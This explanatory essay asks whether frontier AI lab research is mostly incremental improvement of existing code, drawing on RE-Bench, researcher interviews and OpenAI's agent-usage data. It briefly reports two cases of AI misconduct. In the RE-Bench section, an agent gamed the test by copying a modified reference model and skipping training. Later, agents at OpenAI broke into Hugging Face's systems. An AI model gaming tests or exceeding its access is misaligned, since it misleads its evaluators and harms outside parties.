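# Is research at frontier AI labs mostly incremental improvement of existing code?

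## What are starter-code optimization tasks, and why does it matter what lab work consists of?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their chat products and programming tools are built on these models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as a question or a body of code, into an output. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and improving these models, and it includes a great deal of engineering as well as what most people would picture as research.

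Labs now hand parts of that work to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by writing code, running it and reading the results. If agents could do most of AI R&D, models might start to improve much faster, since each generation would help build the next. People who try to forecast whether that is close rely heavily on one type of test, the starter-code optimization task. The tester gives an agent a working machine-learning program and a fixed amount of time to produce a version that runs faster or makes fewer errors. How much a good result shows depends on how much of a lab's work is of this kind, and on how much of the lab's progress comes from it.

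### How a lab makes a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the lab uses an enormous collection of data to adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Labs usually measure how wrong the predictions are with a number called the loss, where lower is better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the pretraining data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and finish tasks. For this stage, the card lists instruction data, records of which answers people preferred, and data for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout both stages, staff run evaluations, which measure what the model can do, to find out whether their last change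 helped.

A model's training recipe is the full set of choices that produce it. It covers the mix of data, the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the learning-rate schedule (how big the updates are at each point in the run) and the reinforcement-learning setup. Kernels are at a much lower level than the recipe. Each kernel is a program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Rewriting a kernel to run faster need not change what the model learns. Every run that uses the faster kernel takes less chip time, so the lab can train for longer or try more things on the same chips.

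Lab work can also be divided by activity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments (which includes most of the coding and data collection), run them, and analyze the results. A starter-code optimization task can involve a little of each, but the tester has already made the biggest decision, what to improve and how to measure it.

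### RE-Bench

The best-known set of these tasks is RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), released in November 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. An earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench (2023), used the same format. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a later benchmark, describes it as 13 machine-learning tasks that measured whether agents could improve a baseline by editing code. RE-Bench also had human experts work on the same problems as the agents, with the same time limits.

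RE-Bench consists of seven environments, each with its own files, instructions, scoring function and allowance of computing power. An expert has about eight hours for each. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the host groups the environments by whether the goal is to cut a program's runtime, lower a model's loss or raise a model's win rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR paper that reuses the environments, note that the human experts were told to get the best performance they could, so nobody stopped early because a result was good enough.

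The Optimize LLM Foundry environment is the purest example of this type of task. The agent receives a working script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an already trained model further on narrower data. The script takes about 300 seconds to run, and the agent has to make it faster while still producing the same trained model. The gains can come from anywhere, including how the script loads data, how it divides work among the chips, and which computations it repeats unnecessarily. The condition that the resulting model stay the same is important. Parikh recalled an agent that skipped the training, modified the reference model, and copied it over as its own result, which met the written criteria with a training time of zero.

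In Fix Embedding, the agent repairs a damaged model rather than speeding up a slow script. A model's embedding is the table that converts each piece of text into the numbers the model computes with. METR scrambled that table in a working model, which now predicts text badly. The agent must recover as much of the lost performance as it can, measured by the model's loss on a collection of web text. To do this, it has to work out what kind of damage was done and devise a repair that fits in the time available.

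Even within RE-Bench, the label "starter-code optimization" fits some environments better than others. It fits the Scaling Law Experiment worst, because the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one and never sees its score while it works. It therefore can't just try changes and keep the ones that help.

Parikh also explained the design choices. METR wanted tasks with a low floor, so that some progress shows up quickly, and a high ceiling, so that eight hours would not exhaust them. It also wanted problems whose solutions are not widely available online. The tasks had to be affordable to run, so no environment uses more than eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), and one needs none. METR set the budget in hours rather than dollars mainly because that was simpler. Human experts cost far more per hour than agents did, so under a dollar budget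 the sensible split between labour and chips would differ between the two, and METR would have had to test for that separately.

The same total number of hours can be divided in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes running RE-Bench on the company's own model with 32 hours per environment, split into 16 two-hour attempts. On most environments, the best attempt counted. More exactly, the company made 24 runs, drew many random samples of 16 from them, and took the maximum of each sample. It left out two of the seven environments because they need internet access. A published RE-Bench score may therefore reflect the luckiest of many short attempts, which is a different achievement from one long stretch of sustained work.

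### How the scoring works

Results measured in seconds, losses and win rates can't be averaged directly, so METR puts them all on a common scale. The scale is set by the score of the starter code, which is the baseline to beat, and the score of the reference solution, a strong solution by the test's authors or an expert.

normalized score = (agent score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

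An agent that changes nothing gets 0, and one that matches the reference solution gets 1. A better result than the reference goes above 1, and a botched edit can go below 0. Take an invented case in which the starter code runs in 100 seconds, the reference solution in 40 and the agent's version in 55. The agent has saved 45 seconds where the reference saved 60:

(55 − 100) / (40 − 100) = −45 / −60 = 0.75

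The minus signs cancel, which is why the same formula works for metrics where lower is better.

In the runtime environments, the raw score is the logarithm of the time, so METR applies the formula to logarithms. Equal ratios therefore count equally, so going from 100 seconds to 50 earns as much as going from 50 to 25. This is reasonable, since the second halving is usually harder, but it changes the score of the invented agent above to about 0.65.

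The choice of measure can make a large difference to a reported result. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model cut the runtime of the fine-tuning script in Optimize LLM Foundry from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The scoring formula gives 1.23 with plain seconds and 1.60 with logarithms. The card describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches neither score and is presumably the ratio of the two runtimes, 94 to 47. None of these figures is exactly a mistake, but a reader who sees "twice as good as the human" needs to know which measure was used.

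To compare agents with a typical expert after a day's work, Kwa and colleagues set a separate pass mark in each environment, equal to the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. This mark is not the same as a score of 1. An agent's run counts as a success if it reaches the mark and as a failure if it doesn't, so an agent can make real progress on an environment and still have a pass rate of zero. It can then appear to improve all at once when its runs start to reach the mark.

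Since 2024, the format has spread to nearly every stage of making a model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) cites separate benchmarks for pretraining, data curation, post-training, training algorithms, and training and serving infrastructure.

### From a test score to a forecast

Suppose agents do very well on all of these. Does it follow that AI progress is about to speed up? Only with some help. The argument needs four premises:

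1. Most of the work at frontier labs is improving existing code.
2. Agents succeed at tasks of that kind.
3. That success carries over to the labs' real work.
4. Doing that work faster makes models improve faster.

None of them is silly, and each can be false while the other three are true.

No agent's score can support a claim about what lab work consists of, because that claim is about companies and the people in them. Perhaps staff spend most of their time on prototype engineering, building the first working version of an experiment, often with a lot of new code. Or perhaps the work that matters is direction-setting, deciding which questions to pursue and which experiments to run. In either case, an agent that is superb at optimizing supplied code would have taken over only a small part of the job. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering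 and leave out work such as generating and ranking research ideas.

The only premise the tests measure directly is that agents succeed at such tasks. It now has strong support, at least on the older tests. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's run logs, the pass rate rises from zero for GPT-4o to 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6.

It is much less clear whether the success carries over to work inside a lab. Test tasks are self-contained, and Kwa and colleagues say theirs usually require far less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. An agent that halves the runtime of a supplied script might, inside a lab, halve the runtime of a function but break other teams' code that depends on it, without anyone noticing at first. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, because fitting AI tools into real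 workplaces is difficult.

Task speed-up is how much faster one piece of work gets done, while research acceleration is how much faster models improve overall. If researchers already have more experiments ready than chips to run them on, an agent that prepares experiments in half the time mostly makes the queue longer. An agent that does kernel work can ease this bottleneck because it reduces the chip time each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues list compute bottlenecks among the things that could dampen acceleration, though they find at least some speed-up plausible.

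It is safer to infer that a model can't automate AI research from a low RE-Bench score than to infer that it can from a high one. Google DeepMind uses the benchmark as a leading indicator in its safety framework because it covers only a narrow subset of what AI researchers do, so models that score low on it are unlikely to accelerate AI progress much. This reasoning assumes only that a system that can't do the narrow part can't do the whole. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do the rest. The company's threshold for automation is a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. When Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human reference solutions on average, Google DeepMind still placed it below the level that would trigger an alert. The test was most useful for forecasting while agents were bad at it. Once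 they are good at it, it no longer offers reassurance, and the argument depends on the other three premises.

### Incremental ideas, existing code, hours and progress

The phrase "incremental improvement of existing code" combines two properties that can occur separately. An idea is incremental if it raises a known metric of an existing system without replacing the system's basic design. Working on existing code means only that the researcher starts from code that is already written.

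Researchers can test a radical idea by editing existing code. Suppose a researcher thinks the standard way a model relates distant words to each other is wrong, and wants to try a replacement. She would sensibly edit the lab's existing training program, replacing that part and leaving the data loading, the optimizer and the evaluation alone. Her change might be two hundred lines in a codebase of a hundred thousand. A record of her week would correctly list it as modifying existing code, even though it would replace the basic design if it worked.

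Starter-code tests have the same ambiguity. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a research repository, a base model, a low-compute metric for checking its progress, and four hours on one GPU. The agent's only objective is to improve the training algorithm, and it submits edited source code. The testers then run that code from scratch under a fixed budget and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent can't access. Adjusting a setting and replacing the whole algorithm both count as improving supplied code, so one can't tell from a high score whether the agent can have large ideas without looking at what it changed. Similarly, evidence that lab staff spend their days working in old codebases does not show that their ideas are small.

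The share of staff time that a kind of work takes also differs from the share of model improvement it produces. Suppose nine members of a ten-person team spend a year tuning kernels, cleaning data and adjusting settings, and together produce a fifth of the year's improvement, while the tenth tries a new reinforcement-learning setup that produces the rest. Incremental work then takes 90 percent of the hours and produces 20 percent of the progress. The reverse could also happen, with a bold project taking most of a team's year and yielding nothing while a few people's small fixes add up. Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for the two, using researchers' time allocation to help track how far automation has gone and other measures to track the pace of AI progress. Knowing how staff spent their hours is not enough to tell which work improved the model, and a list of the year's best ideas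 would not show what most of the staff did.

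## What do people at frontier labs spend their working time on?

No frontier lab appears to have published a study of how many hours its staff spend on writing code, debugging, planning, analysis and other tasks. A lab could do one by asking a few hundred employees to log their time for a month. Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to build software for tracking researchers' time, though they expect this tracking to take more effort than counting staff or chips. For now, the evidence consists of a few dozen interviews, some lab employees' public descriptions of their work, and one company's records of what its staff ask agents to do.

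### Eight researchers in 2024

The most detailed description comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each, finding them through their publications, professional contacts and referrals. Only three worked at a large industry lab or had recently done so. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Half of the eight had experience with large language models at a frontier lab or on a leading open-source project. Most of each hour went on forecasts of automation and the design of tests, which left 10 to 20 minutes to discuss the interviewee's own work. The interviews therefore describe AI research in general, and lab staff supplied only part of that description.

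The eight described roughly the steps that Chan and colleagues later used for their pipeline, but as a cycle in which researchers use the results of one experiment to form the next hypothesis. Throughout, researchers also talk to colleagues and study other people's work. Owen divides forming hypotheses into high-level planning, which is much the same as direction-setting, and detailed planning, which turns an idea into particular experiments. This division roughly follows seniority, with an adviser choosing the idea and a junior colleague working out how to test it. Owen divides the programming needed for an experiment into prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging. Running the experiment means getting chips, spreading the work across many machines and watching for problems.

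The cycle also repeats on a smaller scale within individual steps. If a researcher is implementing a new architecture and the loss is strangely high, she has to form a hypothesis about the cause, run a small experiment to test it, and analyze the results. There may be a bug in the data-loading code, or the architecture may be worse. She could accurately log an hour of this work as debugging, analysis or planning.

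The distinction between prototype and performance engineering matters most for judging starter-code tests. One interviewee did prototype engineering when he noticed something odd in a big model and tried to reproduce it from scratch, in the simplest form he could, in a notebook (an interactive document for running small pieces of code). For performance engineering, he would write a first version, check that it was correct, time it, and then find and rework the slow part. He described this as far more involved than quick experimentation. Owen adds that performance engineering usually means modifying a mature codebase to improve a measurable property, such as speed. Creating a dataset also counts as prototype engineering, and improving an existing one as performance engineering.

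On this definition, performance engineering is almost exactly the work involved in a starter-code optimization task. But prototype engineering can also happen in existing code. One of the eight had spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention from the research literature. Attention is the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, and sparse versions skip many of the comparisons to save computation. Owen treats this sort of work as prototype engineering, although each version has to go into an existing model.

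Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning, since a badly chosen topic can ruin a whole project, but their descriptions suggest that it takes little dedicated time. Owen is cautious about this conclusion because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. People can also rethink a project while debugging, without any record of having done so. All eight said that engineering and debugging can be very time-consuming. This work was the core of most of their jobs, though the more senior people spent less time on it and more on managing others. One interviewee thought that almost anyone in AI who isn't doing engineering is directly managing people who are.

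The interviews produced very few numbers, and those varied widely. One person said that a system able to implement and run well-defined experiments would take over 60 percent of their time. Another guessed that debugging made up about 70 percent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails as debugging. But one interviewee thought that implementing an experiment of the sparse-attention type would account for "hours or days in a multi-month project", and two others roughly agreed. Owen had asked how much time an agent could save them, which is slightly different from asking how they spend their time, and he calls the answers approximate and speculative. He proposed recording researchers' screens to get better estimates.

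Only two of the eight interviewees described running experiments as a substantial job in its own right. One kept a large spreadsheet of training jobs and when each should run. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this work, while those directly involved in large ones found it a serious challenge. Another interviewee said that much of his work was dealing with problems in big computing clusters, which would never appear in a research paper. Because frontier labs run the largest experiments and most interviewees worked elsewhere, the interviews probably understate how much time these labs spend keeping experiments running.

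### Two lab employees on their own days

Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, described his job in an early 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had mostly worked on inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and on making the model and the system around it faster, and had done some work on pretraining. He described a cycle of coming up with an idea, trying it at several scales, and working out what went wrong. He thought outsiders would be surprised by how much of the effort goes into that last step.

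Labs don't have enough chips to test every idea on a full-sized model, so researchers try ideas on small models, then on somewhat larger ones, and check whether the gain follows a predictable curve. A change that helps a small model can hurt a big one, and nobody knows whether a trend will hold until the larger run is done. Researchers therefore have to guess which ideas deserve the next, larger test. According to Douglas, people at labs have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is choosing among them with poor information and understanding why some of them fail, rather than thinking of them or writing huge amounts of code.

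This seems to conflict with Owen's finding that engineering and debugging take most of the time, but much of the conflict is probably about labels. When a run goes badly, the researcher doesn't know whether the idea or the code is at fault. She does the same work either way, but it counts as debugging if the problem was the code and as analyzing results if it was the idea. The guess of 70 percent for debugging covered everything after the code first fails, which must include a good deal of what Douglas calls interpretation. One of Owen's interviewees found bugs hardest when no error appears and the results are simply wrong. In both accounts, a large part of the job is finding out why something didn't work.

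Douglas also said that performance work was easier than this in some respects, though it involved a lot of difficult low-level engineering. Making inference faster was a large part of his own job, so much of his work was close to a starter-code optimization task. By contrast, he had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering research, worked mostly in a notebook and had someone else turn the result into code that the rest of the company could use. If that is right, Radford spent almost all his working time on prototype engineering, while his colleague did quite different work on the same projects.

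Trenton Bricken, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), agreed with much of this in the same conversation. He stressed that one meaningful result takes many experiments. He said his team needed ruthless prioritization and the skill to run an experiment quickly, interpret it, communicate it and move to the next. He counted a lot of that engineering skill as research, which is another reason to be careful with any figure for the share of time spent on "engineering".

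Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted a larger set of interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs and four had left such jobs, far more lab staff than in Owen's study. The questions covered how automation might unfold, what companies would do with the resulting systems, and the risks, so the answers give only glimpses of anyone's working day. Participants commonly described tools that multiplied their productivity. One current lab scientist thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", and 17 of the 25 described a similar path from coding to research. People are unlikely to expect this unless they think code is a big part of the work. But this is weak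 evidence about how researchers spend their hours, because the sample leaned towards people who had published on self-improving AI or thought hard about it, and because they were describing what they believe makes research possible to automate, not how they spend their time.

### What coding agents changed

Most of these accounts come from a time when AI wrote code in small pieces. In the 2024 podcast, Bricken said Anthropic's model Claude could write only small modules for him in the company's codebase. Six of Owen's interviewees expected AI to mostly assist them over the following five years rather than fully take over any significant task. Only two expected agents to implement whole experiments from a plain-language description.

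Two years later, research staff at one frontier lab were giving agents work of that sort every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The change in how people spend their time shows partly in how they get help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve its systems instead. Posts to a main internal support channel also declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

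Owen's finding that engineering takes most of the time may already be out of date for human hours, even if the engineering still needs doing. Suppose a researcher in 2024 spent 30 hours of a 50-hour week writing and debugging code and 20 on everything else. If agents cut the 30 hours to 10 for the same output, code takes a third of her remaining working time, down from 60 percent. She will probably fill the freed hours with more experiments, but the share stays at a third if those need the same mix of work. OpenAI expects a shift in this direction, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

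Working time is harder to categorize in practice, because someone has to read what the agents produce, and it isn't obvious whether checking an agent's code counts as engineering, analysis or management. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, a news report on the company's later figures, reports that testing an experimental tool went from several days' work to one, but that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Some researchers may also choose to keep writing code themselves. One of Owen's interviewees argued that when something is new, writing the code and seeing every decision is part of doing the research, and helps later when something goes wrong.

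### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Owen's breakdown has eleven kinds of work. By 2026, forecasters wanted a finer breakdown, because an improvement on one benchmark might cover only a small part of one of the eleven. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposed a longer list. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by the tasks and skills they require, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its nearest match to a frontier lab researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task it lists for them is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost anything a lab does.

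The replacement contains over sixty tasks in six categories. Decide covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Design covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and Build covers code and datasets. Run covers training runs, evaluation runs, hardware and serving models to users. Analyze covers experiments, models, deployments and outside work, and Communicate covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. The categories have subdivisions, which for Run include watching runs for problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters healthy and keeping the service for users stable. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, where 0 means AI adds nothing and 5 means it does the task with little or no human involvement.

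The list came from a literature review and brainstorming, and it doesn't measure anyone's hours. Its authors split a task in two when they thought AI might automate the halves at very different times, and they added detail to tasks that seemed to need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. These rules are sensible for tracking automation, but they make the number of tasks in a category a poor guide to how long people spend on it. One task might take an hour a month and the next might take most of a week, so if AI can do half of the tasks, it doesn't follow that it can do half of a day's work. Epoch AI notes that posts in this newsletter give their authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

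### What OpenAI's staff ask agents to do

Epoch AI suggested in its post that labs could sort their internal records of AI use into these categories. OpenAI did so within three months, classifying the tokens from its research staff's coding agents by type of work. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the dominant category of what the agents wrote. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Code was still the largest category, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, a news report on the same data, describes it as by far the largest use.

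This is the best published breakdown of work inside a frontier lab by type of task. For several reasons, its large share of coding and very small share of planning don't show how the staff divide their time.

Writing code produces more text than making decisions does. An agent might write tens of thousands of tokens to change how a training program loads its data, while a researcher who spends two days deciding to abandon a project may record the decision in one sentence. Even if agents divided their time among tasks exactly as people do, counting tokens would overstate the share of time spent on coding.

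People also delegate the tasks that agents are good at. OpenAI's agents succeed much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models, so a sensible researcher will hand over more of the monitoring. If agents answer the technical questions that used to fill office hours, agent use for technical help goes up while people spend less time on it. So when a category grows in OpenAI's data, staff might be doing more of that work, or they might have largely stopped doing it themselves.

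Agents also work in parallel, so they can do many hours of work with little human attention. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher might spend twenty minutes describing four changes to a codebase, then spend the afternoon in meetings while the agents do a combined sixteen hours of coding.

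Total token counts also disproportionately reflect the habits of a minority of heavy users. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so even a complete record of their time would cover a wider set of jobs than the word suggests.

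Planning's tiny share of the agent data has two possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. Planning may take little time whoever does it, as Owen's interviewees suggested. Or people may now spend much of their week on planning but do it themselves rather than give it to agents, which would fit OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Only the interviews support the claim that direction-setting is a small part of the job, and they took place before agents took over much of the coding.

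OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, counts documented staff workweeks by research area. Workweeks on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major area. Both new hires and transfers of existing staff contributed to the increase. Growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. The report classifies time by subject, so a week counted under safety might have been spent writing evaluations, debugging a training run or discussing priorities. Still, the figures show that a growing part of the staff's effort has aims other than making models more capable, and any claim about "most of the work" at a lab has to include that effort.

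### Which of this work do starter-code tests resemble?

The kinds of work in Owen's interviews make it possible to compare a lab's work with what a starter-code optimization task asks for.

| Kind of work | How much of it a starter-code optimization task contains |
|---|---|
| Performance engineering | Nearly the whole of it: working code, a stated metric and a fixed budget |
| Prototype engineering | Some, when the best move is to write in a new method |
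| Debugging | Mostly the agent's own mistakes, with exceptions such as the scrambled model in RE-Bench's Fix Embedding |
| Data work | Little, apart from newer benchmarks on data curation |
| Organizing and monitoring runs | Short runs on a few chips, with no shared cluster to manage |
| Analysis | Reading the results of each attempt and choosing the next |
| Direction-setting | Choosing an approach, but not the goal |
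| Communication | Almost none |

Debugging is the most serious gap, because so many of the accounts say it takes a long time. A tester supplies working code, so the agent skips the stage that takes up most coding time, by one interviewee's estimate. The agent will still break things and have to fix them. But three of Owen's interviewees stressed that an error with a clear message is easier to deal with than unwanted behaviour without one, and a reliable score quickly shows the agent when its latest edit has made things worse.

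Data work is harder to classify. Owen's definition of performance engineering includes improving an existing dataset, and one suggestion from his interviews was to test this, with a better model as the measure of success. One interviewee said that creating and curating data takes significant research effort, and that neither of the example tests Owen showed him examined it. A lab employee who adjusts the mix of training data, trains a small model and checks the score is clearly doing incremental improvement, even if she hardly touches the code. Excluding her work would understate how much lab work is incremental, but including it would stretch "improvement of existing code" beyond its natural meaning.

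The tests also involve a little more planning than their name suggests. Another of the eight proposed what he considered a harder challenge for agents, in which nothing is broken and the agent has to choose a change that will improve performance. Owen classes this as high-level planning because most of the difficulty is in deciding what to try. RE-Bench, which METR released three months later, tests much the same skill on a small scale, whereas the proposal was about a large project. An agent that does well on RE-Bench has shown some ability to choose between ideas when the goal is fixed and each attempt takes few resources.

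Communication is easy to overlook because it produces no code. Six of Owen's interviewees said it was important, mostly meaning informal conversation within a project, such as answering a colleague whose work can't continue without them. Douglas said shared codebases become complicated because they have to support many people's research at once. An agent working alone on one script doesn't have to communicate with colleagues or work in a codebase shared with them.

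### How large could the share be?

The answer depends greatly on which work counts. If all engineering counts, including debugging, an estimate of half to perhaps three quarters of a hands-on researcher's time in 2024 fits most of the accounts. Six of Owen's eight interviewees thought that automating well-defined experiments, debugging or both would substantially affect their work, for example by taking over tasks that fill at least half of their hours. The upper figure is a guess that leaves time for reading, meetings, planning and analysis, since nobody described a job without them.

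The share of working time is much smaller if only improving code that already works counts. If someone spends 60 percent of the week implementing experiments and loses 70 percent of that time to debugging, 18 percent of the week (0.60 × 0.30) is left for writing new prototypes and improving working code. Less than a day a week may therefore go to the kind of work that starter-code tests imitate. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages came from different interviewees.

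But labs also employ people whose main job is making models run faster, which was part of Douglas's job, and others who tune data or training settings full time. Across a whole lab, it seems possible that this narrower kind of work takes up between about a tenth and a half of research staff hours. A lower share would be hard to reconcile with jobs like Douglas's, and a higher one with the time people report losing to debugging and working out why experiments fail. This estimate is a judgement from a handful of accounts, and an accurate time log from a single lab could overturn it.

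Both ranges describe the period before coding agents came into daily use. If agents have since taken on a larger share of coding than of other work, as OpenAI's records suggest, then engineering's share of human hours has probably fallen. Its share of all work done by people and agents together may be unchanged or larger, because agents now run for more hours than people work.

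## Does progress come from many small improvements or from a few large changes?

Finding out which work makes models better requires comparing models, or successive versions of one model, and working out what accounts for the difference. People who have tried this appear to disagree. Some think most improvement comes from steady small fixes, while others attribute most of a decade's progress to two or three ideas.

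### The case for small improvements

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. In his account, the field advances when people take a system that works, scale up some aspect of it, such as the data or the computing power, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. He calls much of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. A lot of the remaining research consists of running existing experiments with different settings, and an AI system can choose which settings to vary.

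Clark allows for exceptions, such as the transformer, the 2017 architecture that nearly all language models now use. Another is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parts, so that a very large model needs less computing power to train and run. He doubts that AI can yet invent anything so radical, but thinks it could still advance itself, though more slowly.

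Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote a month later, says more bluntly that "most progress is incremental" and that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. The two pieces share their examples and a line from Thomas Edison about inspiration and perspiration, so they are better counted as one opinion. Clark's view is informed by years inside a frontier lab, though his company also sells the agents that would do the work. Neither piece measures how much of any model's improvement came from small fixes, and most of their numbers describe what agents can do.

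The arithmetic behind the claim is that efficiency gains multiply. Suppose a team makes twenty changes, and each one independently makes training 3 percent more efficient:

1.03 × 1.03 × … (twenty times) = 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81

If a team makes 20 changes that each get 3 percent more out of the same chips, and the gains compound, it ends up with about 80 percent more without having had a striking idea. Matching one tenfold gain would take 78 such changes, which is not many given how many people a lab employs.

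In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers changes that let it reach the same result with less computing power. The saving is frequently a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10. By these figures, thirteen of the small changes combined save slightly more than one of the very large ones. Which kind matters more therefore depends on how often each occurs, and "every once in a while" is too vague to settle that.

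Independence is a strong assumption, because two changes may fix the same weakness, and then the second adds little to the first. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap for a set of well-known changes to language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times, about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. The same discount would reduce the combined effect of the twenty 3 percent gains from 1.8 times to about 1.5. The set included a new architecture, so the discount for minor tweaks could be quite different, but the full 1.8 is unlikely.

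Other parts of computing offer some support for the incremental view. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software tended to be incremental and to form fairly smooth curves over time.

### The case for a few large changes

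A smooth curve of algorithmic progress is weaker evidence for many small improvements than it looks, because one large change can also produce it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that the field adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. In his scenario, the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. An analyst who compared the new models with the old design would measure a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, a steady rise of nearly 40 percent a year, even though no one had improved an algorithm during that time.

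People who credit progress mostly to rare changes usually cite three, including the transformer, which replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can process every piece of a passage at once and learn which pieces are relevant to each other.

With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Compute-optimal scaling is about finding the best balance between the two. A 2020 rule named after its lead author, Jared Kaplan, favoured bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it.

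The third is reinforcement learning on reasoning, which trains a model to work through problems at length in writing by rewarding it when the final answer is right. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that it improved early reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times more compute (arithmetic operations) in training would have. These models also cost more to run, since they produce much more text per answer.

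Whatever the size of the gains, many small improvements only make sense within a particular design. Researchers found better ways to give a transformer the position of each word in a passage, but an LSTM processes words in order and doesn't need that information separately. Likewise, nobody could have tuned the rewards for reasoning before labs trained models to reason. On this view, a large change makes new small improvements possible, and these eventually become scarce without another large change.

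### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a good way to test both views. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on web text as fast as they can, using eight high-end GPUs. The model started with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Each new record builds on the code of the one before, so the contest is much like a starter-code optimization task that has run for two years. The code for every record is public.

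According to an analysis METR published in April 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, or an average of about 4.6 percent per record. These gains are an example of the compounding argument, and they don't require assuming that the improvements are independent, because each change had to beat the record with all the earlier changes already in the code.

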